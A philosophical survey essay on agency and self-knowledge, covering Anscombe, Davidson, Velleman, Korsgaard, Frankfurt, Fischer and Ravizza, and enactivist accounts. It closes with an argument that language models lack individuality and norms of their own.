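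This order connects the two kinds of knowledge. "Replenishing the water supply" describes what the man is doing and also explains why he is moving his arm. If he knew only that his arm was going up and down, he would know what he was doing under the narrowest description, but not why he was doing it. Frey (2023) goes further, arguing that knowing what one is doing and knowing the supposed good of doing it are the same practical self-knowledge. Her model is the typical intentional action, so her view allows that people sometimes doodle for no particular reason.

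Suppose instead that the man is paid to pump, finds out that the water is poisoned, and carries on. "I didn't care about that", he says, "I was only doing my job". He knows that he is poisoning people, but his answer gives no aim that the poisoning serves, so Anscombe doesn't count it as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention counts it as intentional because it is a foreseen result of something he intends. Both sides can agree that he knows he is poisoning people but isn't pumping in order to poison them.

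An agent can't make something her reason just by saying so. Anscombe points out that someone who claims to do one thing in order to bring about another can't also accept that the second won't happen if she does the first. If the baker admits that raising her price will lose her more money than it brings in, and raises it anyway, she isn't doing it to keep the shop solvent.

Anscombe also denied that reasons are causes, and here she disagreed with Davidson. According to Singh, she thought that to give a motive is to interpret an action. Saying that love of truth caused a man to speak really means that he spoke "in that he loved the truth". A motive can also lie in the past, as when someone kills a man to avenge his own brother's death. That death is a reason for the killing, not merely a trigger, because the killer sees it as a harm and sees his own act as doing harm in return. If Anscombe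 is right, people who explain their own actions aren't reporting what they found by investigating causes, so it is less surprising that they can usually explain them at once.

### The shopper and the detective

The man at the pump can say what he is doing without looking. Anscombe calls this non-observational knowledge, and a simpler example is knowing how our limbs are arranged. But replenishing a water supply is an event in the world, and a burst pipe could prevent it. Anscombe still resists dividing the man's knowledge into an intention he knows without looking and an actual event he has to look to find out about, because this turns the intention into an inner event that comes before the action and could be complete without it.

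Her alternative begins with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But suppose there is wheat flour in the basket. If the shopper's list says rye flour, his mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by changing what is in the basket. If the detective's list says rye flour, his mistake is in what he wrote, and he corrects the list. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on Anscombe, 1998). In the supermarket company, the pricing plan works like the shopper's list, and the press office's record like the detective's.

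A shopping list isn't yet knowledge, though, and a shopper who wrongly thinks he is buying rye flour doesn't know what he is buying. Anscombe's example of practical knowledge is a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without being able to see it or getting any reports about it. If the workers carry out his orders, he knows what they are building because he decided it. Many readers take the example to mean that he would in some sense have this knowledge whatever happened on the site. Özaltun rejects that reading and argues that practical knowledge is knowledge of what actually happens.

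### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe took from Thomas Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary "speculative" knowledge is "derived from the objects known". The detective's knowledge depends on what is in the basket, while what is in the basket depends on the shopper's knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what sort of cause Anscombe meant.

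An obvious candidate is an efficient cause, which produces a movement the way a push does. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, examines two theories of self-knowledge that treat action this way. Hanna Pickard's theory is that we know what we are doing through body sense, the feeling of our limbs moving. Newstead objects that this feedback takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, while a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she will write before she picks up the chalk. People also know that they are raising an arm without knowing which muscles are contracting. Christopher Peacocke relies instead on the regular link between trying to do something and doing it. Newstead thinks this suits "I am reaching for that apple" better than "I am going to buy apples tomorrow", which Anscombe also wanted to explain.

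Newstead prefers to read Anscombe as talking about a formal cause, which is whatever makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, illustrates this reading with Vashti, who is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast. Nothing in a physical description of the hand and the egg makes the cracking a means to a breakfast. Vashti's understanding of what she is doing relates her movements as means to that end, and without it she wouldn't be making breakfast.

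Schwenkler thinks this is right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how Vashti's knowledge affects what her hands do. He takes the missing part from Aquinas, who held that practical knowledge "aims at production". Vashti uses her knowledge to keep what she is doing in line with what she means to do. If she sees a piece of shell in the bowl, she takes it out. Her knowledge can therefore depend on her eyes and still be practical, because she uses it to make the soufflé.

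This reading makes Anscombe's phrase easier to believe but weakens her claim. Schwenkler argues that only an agent like God, who needs no existing materials, would necessarily know everything he was intentionally doing. Vashti depends on eggs and an oven that may not work as she expects, so she can be wrong about what she is doing, or do something intentionally without knowing it.

### Making sense to oneself

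David Velleman complained, in a remark that Schwenkler quotes, that Anscombe's practical knowledge seemed "not just causally perverse but epistemically mysterious". He later softened this criticism, but his own theory explains the same phenomenon with ordinary beliefs and desires. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why. The walker can see that he is walking up Fifth Avenue, but he stops because he no longer understands what he is doing. Velleman takes this to show that people have a standing desire to make sense to themselves.

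If people want to understand what they are doing, they have a motive to do what they already expect to do. Once the baker believes that she will raise her price on Monday, leaving it unchanged would puzzle her, so the belief makes her more likely to raise it. Her knowledge of what she will do is then a cause of her doing it, in a sense that Davidson could accept. On Velleman's view, this aim of understanding what one is doing distinguishes full action from other purposeful behaviour.

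His best-known case, from the 1992 paper *What Happens When Someone Acts?*, is about a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. He responds more and more sharply to the friend's offhand comments, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this was why he had spoken so harshly. His desires caused the resolution and the resolution caused the harsh words, without any accident like the one that loosened the climber's grip. Yet he may feel that his resentment produced the harsh words and that he himself had no part in it.

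This man could score high on the measures of goal-directedness, since the goal of ending the friendship predicts what he says. He would still fail Anscombe's test, because if someone had asked him during the conversation why he was ending the friendship, he would have said he wasn't aware that he was. He could have explained each reply by saying that the friend's remarks annoyed him. But he never had the chance to ask himself whether his grievances were worth losing a friend over, because he didn't know he was deciding that.

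The resentment may still have been his. The friend would be entitled to blame him, and Nomy Arpaly has described people who seem to deserve credit for acting on motives they misunderstand. The man's behaviour also made sense to him at the time, since he thought he was merely answering insults. So an agent's feeling that his behaviour makes sense can't be enough for authorship. His explanation of it also has to be true, and he may not be able to tell whether it is.

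### Taking a stand on one's own desires

Christine Korsgaard gives a different account of why recognizing one's motives matters. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that a person who notices a desire can step back from it and ask whether it is a reason to act. Until she answers, she has an impulse but no reason. She answers by asking whether acting on the desire fits her practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being a parent or a citizen. If the baker notices that she wants to charge as much as her rival, she can ask whether a decent shopkeeper would set a price this way. When she endorses the desire and acts on it, the action is her own rather than merely something the desire caused in her.

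In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard holds that animals act. A cat stalking a bird, for example, acts on principles that its instincts supply. She thinks only creatures that can step back from their desires need to endorse them.

Endorsement counts only if the agent endorses the motive that actually moves her. If the baker approves of her worry about costs but is really moved by rivalry, she has endorsed the wrong motive. On Korsgaard's view, agents must therefore be reasonably good at telling which of their motives is moving them.

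In his 1971 article on desires about desires, Harry Frankfurt describes a creature he calls a wanton, which acts on its desires but has no preference about which of them should move it. He compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One also wants to stop, and wants that desire to win, so he feels defeated when he takes the drug. The other, a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which wins. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and allows that a wanton may be very good at working out how to get what it wants.

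A wanton may also know exactly which desire is moving it, so self-knowledge isn't enough for what Frankfurt calls a person. If the hotel chain's purchasing system kept a perfect record of what caused each bid but had no preference about what should cause its bids, it would still be a wanton.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should represent the person any more than her other desires do. Velleman's theory offers an answer. A person can step back from almost any motive and consider whether to act on it, but doing so already involves wanting to act in a way that makes sense. She can't keep deliberating if she disowns that desire, so it is a good candidate for the part of her that decides.

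Velleman, Korsgaard and Frankfurt disagree about what makes someone the author of an action, but their views all support the conclusion that a system moved by motives it does not recognise is active without being the author of what it does. For Velleman, its behaviour isn't guided by an understanding of itself. For Korsgaard, it can't have endorsed what moves it. For Frankfurt, it can act on the desire it would have wanted to act on only by luck. The system doesn't have to recognise other kinds of cause, so a person can be the author of a price rise without knowing about her own neurons.

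### Sisyphus with a mop

The view that a full agent must know why it acts would be hard to defend if people often didn't know even what they were doing. In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock argues that this must sometimes happen. He argues against the practical knowledge principle, which holds that anyone who is intentionally doing something knows that she is intentionally doing it.

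Defenders of the principle argue from what it takes for a process to be under way. If someone flicks a stone just hard enough to move it a few centimetres down a hill, it isn't rolling to the bottom, because it would stop even if nothing got in its way. Similarly, Ann is walking to the shop only if her arrival there would be no accident. When she is walking there intentionally, it would be no accident because of her own plan and her skill in carrying it out. So her picture of what she is doing is true, and not by luck, which looks like knowledge. The argument also gives defenders a reason to set aside Davidson's example of a man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether he is succeeding, since his success depends too much on luck.

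Piñeros Glasscock's counterexample doesn't depend on luck of that kind. Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. The water is clean at noon and slowly gets dirtier, until by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Sisyphus mops throughout, paying full attention. At noon he is certain that he is cleaning the floors, and at midnight he is certain that he isn't. In between, his confidence gradually falls. The argument then runs as follows:

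1. Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors at noon.
2. Whenever he is intentionally cleaning them, he knows that he is.
3. Whenever he knows this, he is still intentionally cleaning them a millisecond later.

Applying the second and third claims repeatedly, about 43 million times in all, leads to the false conclusion that Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors at midnight, so at least one of the claims must be false.

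The third claim comes from Timothy Williamson's idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. Sisyphus can't tell one millisecond from the next. If he had stopped cleaning by the next one, his belief that he was cleaning would have been true only by luck. Similarly, a traveller who points at the one real barn in a district full of fake ones and calls it a barn is right, but most philosophers would say that he doesn't know it. Piñeros Glasscock therefore gives up the second claim and concludes that there must be moments when Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors and doesn't know it.

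Piñeros Glasscock uses Anscombe's director to argue that practical knowledge is not exempt, even though Sisyphus decides his action rather than just observing it. Suppose the electrician follows every order perfectly and all the other workers ignore theirs. The director's belief about the wiring is true, but he would have believed the same about the plumbing and been wrong, so he doesn't know about the wiring either. He can't know from his orders whether his workers are obedient, and in the same way Sisyphus can't know about the water from his intentions.

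Limiting the view to purely mental actions doesn't help. In another case, an exhausted volunteer tries to keep moving her finger for as long as she can as she falls asleep. Her commitment fades gradually, so at some point she is still trying but doesn't know it. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that knowledge is the function of the will, much as it is the function of perception. Perception can work well and still not produce knowledge, as with the traveller among the fake barns.

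Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, accept the argument but deny that it shows people can act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. They propose that someone who acts intentionally must know that she is doing the thing, but needn't know that she is doing it intentionally. So at noon Sisyphus knows that he is cleaning the floors. It follows that he is cleaning them a millisecond later, but not that he is doing so intentionally. The principle covers only intentional action, so we can't apply it again to continue the chain.

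Beddor and Pavese keep the requirement because they think it explains control. A clown who tumbles on purpose knows that he is tumbling by using his knowledge of how to tumble, whereas a clumsy person may only notice that he is falling. In another case, a man called Fred must type a ten-digit code to stop a nuclear reactor from exploding. He types ten digits at random and they happen to be right. He didn't enter the correct code intentionally, and he didn't know that he was entering it. Beddor and Pavese object that if knowledge is only what the will normally produces, we still don't know what to say about unusual cases like Fred's.

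Their solution requires that people can do every kind of action unintentionally. If people could only greet someone intentionally, then anyone who was still greeting a millisecond later would still be doing so intentionally, and the chain would start again. Anscombe thought that some actions can only be done intentionally. Beddor and Pavese reply that there are no such actions. This is plausible for hiring or paying, since a clerk can pay the wrong person by pressing the wrong key, but it is harder to believe about lying.

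Sisyphus's problem is about knowing what he is doing, and he could know all along why he is mopping. But the argument seems to apply to motives as well. Suppose the baker at first keeps her price high because of her costs, and over several months rivalry gradually replaces costs as her reason. If acting for a reason always meant knowing that one was acting for it, the same steps would show that her costs were still her reason at the end. Beddor and Pavese's solution doesn't help here, because it relies on a distinction between doing something and doing it intentionally, and acting for a reason allows no similar distinction. Keeping the strict requirement would mean rejecting the margin for error or denying that one reason can gradually replace another.

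A looser requirement avoids the problem. A full agent might be one who usually knows why she acts and can often find out when she doesn't. The man who quarrelled with his friend could meet this standard because he eventually worked out what he had been doing, even though he wasn't the author of the quarrel.

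## The view that acting for reasons needs no self-knowledge

Many philosophers reject even this looser requirement. On their view, the baker acts for a reason if that reason produces her action, whether or not she can report it. This follows fairly directly from Davidson's theory, on which her reason is a desire and a belief that cause her to raise the price. She can then be as ignorant of her reason as she can be of her own desires. As Singh points out, an observer could then learn why she acted by finding out which mental states caused her action, even if she knew nothing about them.

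Anscombe thought nobody could act for a reason without knowing it. She accepted that people can answer "I don't know why I did it", but she called such actions voluntary rather than intentional, and she denied that the person might have had "a reason, if only he knew it". If a psychoanalyst later persuades him to accept something as his reason, that doesn't show he acted for it. Singh thinks Anscombe must also deny that people can be wrong about their reasons, as opposed to the causes of what they did. That denial is hard to accept, since people seem to misjudge their own motives fairly often.

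### The carbon-copier and Huckleberry Finn

Davidson's counterexample to Anscombe is a man making carbon copies. The man presses hard as he writes on the top sheet of a stack, hoping to make ten copies, but he can't tell whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, Davidson thinks, the man is making ten copies intentionally, though all he knows is that he is trying. Kieran Setiya's entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. Someone recovering from paralysis tries to clench a fist behind his back while under anaesthetic. He succeeds, and seems to do it intentionally, but he may not believe that he is doing it.

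Some defenders of Anscombe reply that these people intend only to try. But then the copier would have done everything he intended even if only three copies came out, which seems wrong. Others appeal to how we talk about unfinished actions. Someone who steps off the kerb is crossing the road even if a car is about to hit her, so perhaps the copier is making ten copies, and knows it, even if he has to go over the page again. This reply works less well for future actions, because a forgetful man can intend to post his bills on the way to work without believing that he will. A third reply is that belief comes in degrees and forming an intention makes someone more confident that he will do the thing. This preserves a link between intention and belief but no longer guarantees knowledge.

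Even if Davidson is right about the copier, the example doesn't show that someone can act for a reason without knowing what it is. The man doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but he knows why he is pressing so hard. A better example would be someone who doesn't know his reason.

Nomy Arpaly finds an example in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy from a slave-owning part of the United States, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Everyone Huck knows thinks helping a runaway is a kind of theft, and he has never doubted it. His conscience bothers him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on the raft is white or black, he says white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his weakness.

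Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call Huck's case "inverse akrasia", because he does the right thing against his own mistaken judgement. Jonathan Bennett had earlier described the case as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and his bad morality. Arpaly thinks Huck is moved by more than sympathy. Over their time together, he has gradually come to see Jim as a human being like himself, though he has never put this into words. On her reading, this stops him from handing Jim over. Jim's humanity also makes it right to protect him, so Huck acts for the reason that makes his action right. Arpaly gives him moral credit because he cares about what matters morally, even though he thinks morality requires him to hand Jim over.

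Huck knows what he is doing, since he knows that he is lying to protect Jim. But if Arpaly is right, he is wrong about why he is doing it. He also can't have endorsed his motive in Korsgaard's sense, because he is ashamed of what he did.

*Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) questions this reading. It calls the inverse akrasia "alleged" and argues for moral incapacity, where someone finds he can't bring himself to do something. If Huck couldn't hand Jim over, it is less clear that he acted for a reason. But this incapacity would not be like paralysis, and it might come from seeing Jim as a person.

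The end of the novel fits Arpaly's account less well. Jim is a prisoner again, and Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate escape plan, which keeps Jim locked up for weeks when they could have freed him much sooner. If Huck reliably responded to Jim's humanity, he would surely have objected more. He may still deserve credit for the lie, but he seems to respond to Jim's humanity only some of the time.

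Animals and young children also seem to act for reasons they cannot state. A dog that finds the front gate shut and goes round to the back seems to do so because the front gate is shut. A toddler who stops reaching for the biscuit tin once she sees that it is empty seems to have a reason for stopping. It would be odd if she began to act for reasons only when she learned to answer "Why?".

Anscombe's followers can agree that the dog's behaviour has a purpose. As Setiya explains, they distinguish this from acting for a reason. On their view, acting for a reason involves knowing an explanation of one's action that cites the reason. He adds that such knowledge needn't involve conscious belief, so the toddler might count as acting for a reason, and perhaps even Huck. But if someone can know her reason without having words for it or being conscious of it, it is hard to say what evidence would show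 that she knows it, beyond the evidence that she acts on it.

### Why causation isn't enough

Davidson's followers have to explain what it is for a reason to produce an action. In Davidson's own example, a climber's wish to be rid of the weight of the man he is holding unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. The wish causes the movement, but the climber doesn't act for that reason, so causation isn't enough. In Setiya's example, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. Philosophers call these routes from attitude to movement deviant causal chains.

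We can't solve the problem by allowing only direct causes, because every intention works through nerves and muscles. Many causal theorists divide the problem into two kinds of case. In the first, the agent does the first part of what he planned and the rest goes wrong. In one of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We would naturally say that this wasn't his plan. The climber is a harder case, because things go wrong before he has done anything. Here some philosophers appeal to guidance, which also occurs outside intentional action. Singh mentions recent attempts that use dispositions.

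If the climber let go on purpose, he would guide the movement. If the rope caught on his finger, he would open his hand wider. If the man below found a foothold and took his own weight, the climber would probably hold on. When his hand loosens because he is unnerved, he makes neither adjustment. In the original case, then, the movement doesn't seem to depend on the reason flexibly enough to count as guided.

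Anscombe didn't think any repair of this kind could work. Whatever causal link we found, she said, we could still ask whether the climber let go in order to be rid of the weight. She thought the reason was part of the action's structure, not a separate cause. But Singh notes Sarah Paul's argument that accounts like Anscombe's have their own deviance problem, so the climber example doesn't clearly favour either side.

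### Testing whether someone responds to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza put sensitivity to reasons at the centre of their theory of moral responsibility. They hold that responsibility requires "guidance control", which an agent has over an action if the action comes from the agent's own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

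They look at the mechanism, rather than at everything the agent could have done, because of cases like one in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006). Jones keeps some money. Unknown to him, the Devil is watching, and would have made him keep it if he had shown any sign of doing otherwise, such as a blush. Jones couldn't have done anything else, but the Devil never had to step in. Fischer thinks that Jones can still be responsible, because he kept the money through his own reasoning. The test is therefore what the kind of mechanism that actually operated would have led to if the reasons had been different. What Jones would do under the Devil's control doesn't count, because a different mechanism would be at work.

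Responding to reasons has two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn them into choices and actions. Fischer and Ravizza consider three standards, each of which concerns situations where there is sufficient reason to do something else:

- Strong responsiveness: whenever there is such a reason, the agent would recognise it and act on it.
- Weak responsiveness: there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise such a reason and act on it.
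- Moderate responsiveness: the agent would recognise such reasons, including some moral ones, in a range of situations that form an understandable pattern, and would act on one in at least one situation.

In their chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza argue that strong responsiveness to reasons demands too much and weak responsiveness too little. They settle on moderate responsiveness, which sets a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them.

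Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain these conditions with someone who buys a $50 concert ticket. We can extend their example to three buyers, all of whom buy the ticket at $50 through ordinary deliberation. Suppose that in every situation below there is sufficient reason not to buy:

| Situation | Careful buyer | Weak-willed fan | Erratic buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
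| The ticket costs $500, which none of them can spare | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, buys anyway | Sees the reason, doesn't buy |
| It costs $50, but the buyer promised that money to a friend for rent | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, buys anyway | Sees the reason, doesn't buy |
| It costs $5 million | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, doesn't buy |
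| It costs $6 million | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Sees the reason, doesn't buy | Doesn't see the reason, would buy |

Only the careful buyer could be strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, the fan wouldn't be responsible for spending his friend's rent money, and neither would anyone else who gave in to temptation. All three buyers are weakly responsive, since each would refuse at $5 million. But the erratic buyer sees that $5 million is too much and doesn't see that $6 million is. Todd and Tognazzini say that unless something makes sense of this, we should conclude that he isn't responsible for buying the ticket even at $50. The careful buyer and the fan are moderately responsive. The fan qualifies even though he ignores the moral reason, because he only has to recognise moral reasons, not act on them.

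We can fill in the table without asking the buyers to explain themselves. A buyer has to know something about the ticket and her bank balance to recognise that $5 million is too much, but she doesn't have to know her own motives. She might tell everyone that she loves Mahler when she really wants people to see her at the concert, and the entries in her row could be exactly the same.

These standards give a different answer from Arpaly's in some cases. Todd and Tognazzini describe receptivity as the ability to recognise that certain facts count for or against an action. Huck sees Jim as a person, but he never concludes that this counts against turning him in. If recognition requires such a judgement, Huck isn't receptive to the reason Arpaly praises him for acting on. Dogs and toddlers would also not be moderately responsive if they can't recognise moral reasons. They may still act for other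 kinds of reasons, since Fischer and Ravizza set out to explain responsibility, which requires more than acting for reasons.

### Blind spots and phobias

Todd and Tognazzini argue that someone could be moderately responsive to reasons without being responsible. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about yours. He recognises plenty of other reasons and sometimes acts on them, so he seems to be moderately responsive. But it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. If we say instead that his blind spot disrupts the pattern of reasons he recognises, so that he isn't moderately responsive, then he also isn't responsible for slapping someone else, Jessica, although he knows that her pain matters.

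One could reply that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. Todd and Tognazzini find this fairly plausible, since we wouldn't believe a man who claimed to see why he should keep a promise to Jim but not one to Jill. But they can then change the example so that Tony can't recognise pain as a reason at all, though he remains receptive to every other type of reason. They suggest also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason that actually exists. This seems right, and not only in Tony's case, since a good general record of responding to reasons doesn't show that someone could have responded to the particular reason he ignored.

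Alfred Mele's objection concerns reactivity. He imagines Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of fire. If his house had been burning on the day of the wedding, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. That one possible situation is enough to make him weakly reactive, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account he is responsible for staying at home. Mele thinks this is wrong, because Fred isn't responsible for his phobia and almost nothing could get him to leave the house.

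Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible but say they wouldn't be inclined to blame him. People can be responsible for neutral acts, so responsibility doesn't entail deserving blame. They also want to distinguish Fred from someone with an irresistible urge and from someone whose brain a scientist is controlling. Fred's urge is very strong, but he can resist it. They hold that "reactivity is all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any such reason. On this view, the fire shows that Fred could have gone out just for the wedding.

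This last claim is the weakest part of their reply. A woman who can lift a car off her trapped child can't necessarily lift one to look for a coin. Perhaps the fire example shows only that one terror can overcome another. One could even say that fear of the fire would be a different mechanism, in which case the example is no evidence about the mechanism that kept Fred at home. But Fischer and Ravizza admit that they have no worked-out theory for telling mechanisms apart, and rely on what seems natural.

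By 2006, Fischer had become more open to Mele's suggestion of a stricter standard of reactivity, with "spheres of responsiveness", under which reacting only in remote and extreme situations might not be enough for responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* goes further and argues that responsibility requires a much stronger "regular reasons-responsiveness". A stricter standard would excuse Fred, but it must not also excuse the weak-willed fan. Fischer concedes that it may be hard to say exactly where to draw the line.

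Fred also shows that self-knowledge doesn't guarantee control. He can correctly explain why he is at home, but he can hardly act on any reason to leave. If Arpaly is right about Huck, then Huck acts on a good reason even though he gives the wrong explanation for what he does.

### Making a mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza do ask for one kind of self-understanding, because they require the mechanism to be the agent's own. They illustrate this with Judith, who has always hated violence. Scientists secretly give her a very strong urge to hit people, and she hits a friend. She would have resisted if resisting were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation, and her implanted mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons. Michael Bratman thinks she is to blame for giving in to an urge she could have resisted. Fischer and Ravizza find this too harsh. They hold that she isn't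 responsible, because she hasn't made the new mechanism her own, though she might later.

A person makes a mechanism her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which normally happens gradually as she grows up. In Fischer's summary, she must see that her choices have effects in the world, accept that other people can fairly respond to her actions with attitudes such as resentment and respect, and base this view of herself on the evidence. Fischer calls the account "subjective" because it depends partly on how the agent sees herself, and "historical" because it depends on how she came to have the mechanism.

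Fischer and Ravizza's account therefore requires some self-knowledge, but much less than Velleman's or Korsgaard's. The baker has to see herself as someone whose decisions change prices and who can fairly be criticised for those decisions. She doesn't have to know whether costs or rivalry led to this particular increase. Fischer and Ravizza say explicitly that an agent needn't know everything about how a mechanism works or where its inputs came from. If rivalry influenced the baker through her ordinary deliberation, she owns the price rise even if she is mistaken about her motive.

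The case of Velleman's quarrelling man is less clear. If he would have softened on hearing that his friend was ill, then his hostility was open to at least some reasons, and the friend has grounds for blaming him. But he must also own the mechanism that produced it. He probably does if his resentment worked through his ordinary way of deciding what to say, but he may not if it worked by a separate route that he had never taken responsibility for. The verdict therefore depends again on how we tell mechanisms apart.

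Critics have challenged the ownership requirement as both too strict and too weak. Mele describes a philosopher, Phil, who concludes after much reflection that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. Phil still cares about other people and behaves much as before, but he no longer accepts that anyone could fairly resent him. Fischer and Ravizza at first held that Phil wasn't responsible, which would let people escape responsibility by adopting a theory. Fischer later said that he might drop the condition about accepting other people's reactions. An agent would then need only a well-founded belief that her choices make a difference. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018) argues that ownership and responsiveness together can still fall short of guidance control, offering as a counterexample someone who acts intentionally through a suitably responsive process for which they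 have taken responsibility.

### Correcting reasons one can't state

The strongest remaining argument for self-knowledge is that people need it to improve. If the baker knows that she raised her price out of rivalry, she can ask whether rivalry is a good enough reason. It is hard to see how she could reject a reason she didn't know she had.

People can correct many mistakes without knowing why they acted. A cook who oversalts the soup uses less salt the next day, and a toddler who finds the tin empty looks somewhere else. They only have to notice the result. Correcting a reason is different, because the action may have succeeded. If the baker wanted to match her rival's price and did, she can't learn from the result that her reason was bad.

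Reflection can also make people act worse. If Huck had set out to correct himself, he would have tried to become the sort of boy who turns Jim in, because he thought his mistake was being too weak to do it. He acted better than he would have if he had followed his considered view. This is good evidence that acting well doesn't depend on knowing one's reasons, but it doesn't show that Huck was better off without that knowledge. If he had realised that he protected Jim because Jim was a person, he might have begun to doubt what he had learned about slavery and might have stood up to Tom Sawyer.

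Being wrong about one's own reasons can also make other people's criticism less effective. Suppose the baker sincerely believes that she raised her price because of her costs, when the real reason was rivalry. A customer shows her that the mill never raised its charges. She accepts this, finds another justification, and leaves the price where it is. A month later her rival cuts his price, and she cuts hers the same afternoon. Her pricing was responsive to a reason all along, but the customer had criticized only the reason she believed she had.

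## The view that only living or conscious beings are agents

If Huck, a toddler and a dog can all act for reasons they cannot state, self-knowledge doesn't distinguish agents from everything else. But responsiveness alone may be too broad a test, because the purchasing system also changes its offer when supply changes. Some philosophers instead consider what kind of system is responding. Enactivists, who explain minds through the activity by which organisms keep themselves going, hold that an agent must have something of its own at stake. Others, following John Searle, hold that an agent's states must mean something to the agent itself. Both groups would exclude current language models, regardless of what those models achieve.

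### The bacterium and the sugar

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from a description they expect few people to dispute. An agent is a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. They draw three conditions for agency from this: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group a desk, a lamp and a pen into one "workplace", but nothing in the objects makes them a unit. If every system got its boundary from an observer, we would have to ask where the observer's own boundary came from, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must draw its own boundary. If they are right, the person measuring agency cannot choose every part of the frame that Abel and his co-authors describe.

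Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and the world. This can't just be a matter of supplying the energy, because a gliding bird supplies very little. Nor can we always read it off the movements. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way once they are in the air. The difference is that the diver changed the conditions of her own interaction with the world, from standing on rock to falling freely. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as:

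dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, and the asymmetry between agent and environment is in p, the conditions that the agent itself can change during a period T, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock.

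Normativity means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in her own body, but they don't succeed or fail by any standard of hers, so they aren't actions.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane that encloses it, and the membrane keeps the metabolism running. Without nutrients it would fall apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. It also adjusts the rotation of its flagella so that it tends to move to where there is more sugar. The table gives this and other test cases from Barandiaran and colleagues:

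| Case | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person having a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

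A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but nobody thinks it is an agent. According to Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024), Di Paolo deals with such cases by requiring an agent to be adaptive as well as self-maintaining. An adaptive system can tell better conditions from worse ones and adjust its behaviour before it breaks down, which requires failure to come in degrees. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) treats this requirement as a central problem for the approach, since an organism that could only be alive or dead could not go hungry and recover.

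### What a language model lacks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and find that the models fail two and partly fail the other.

A language model doesn't separate itself from its surroundings, because people build, power and maintain it, and its own activity produces none of its parts. It isn't even clear whether the individual would be the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing.

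The model also has no norms of its own. Engineers trained it to reduce an error score they had chosen, and nothing happens to it if it answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that models can often find mistakes in their answers when asked, but don't notice them otherwise. They also report that developers now build self-checking into reasoning models, which weakens this evidence. Their main point doesn't depend on it, because a model that checks its work is still applying a standard its trainers set.

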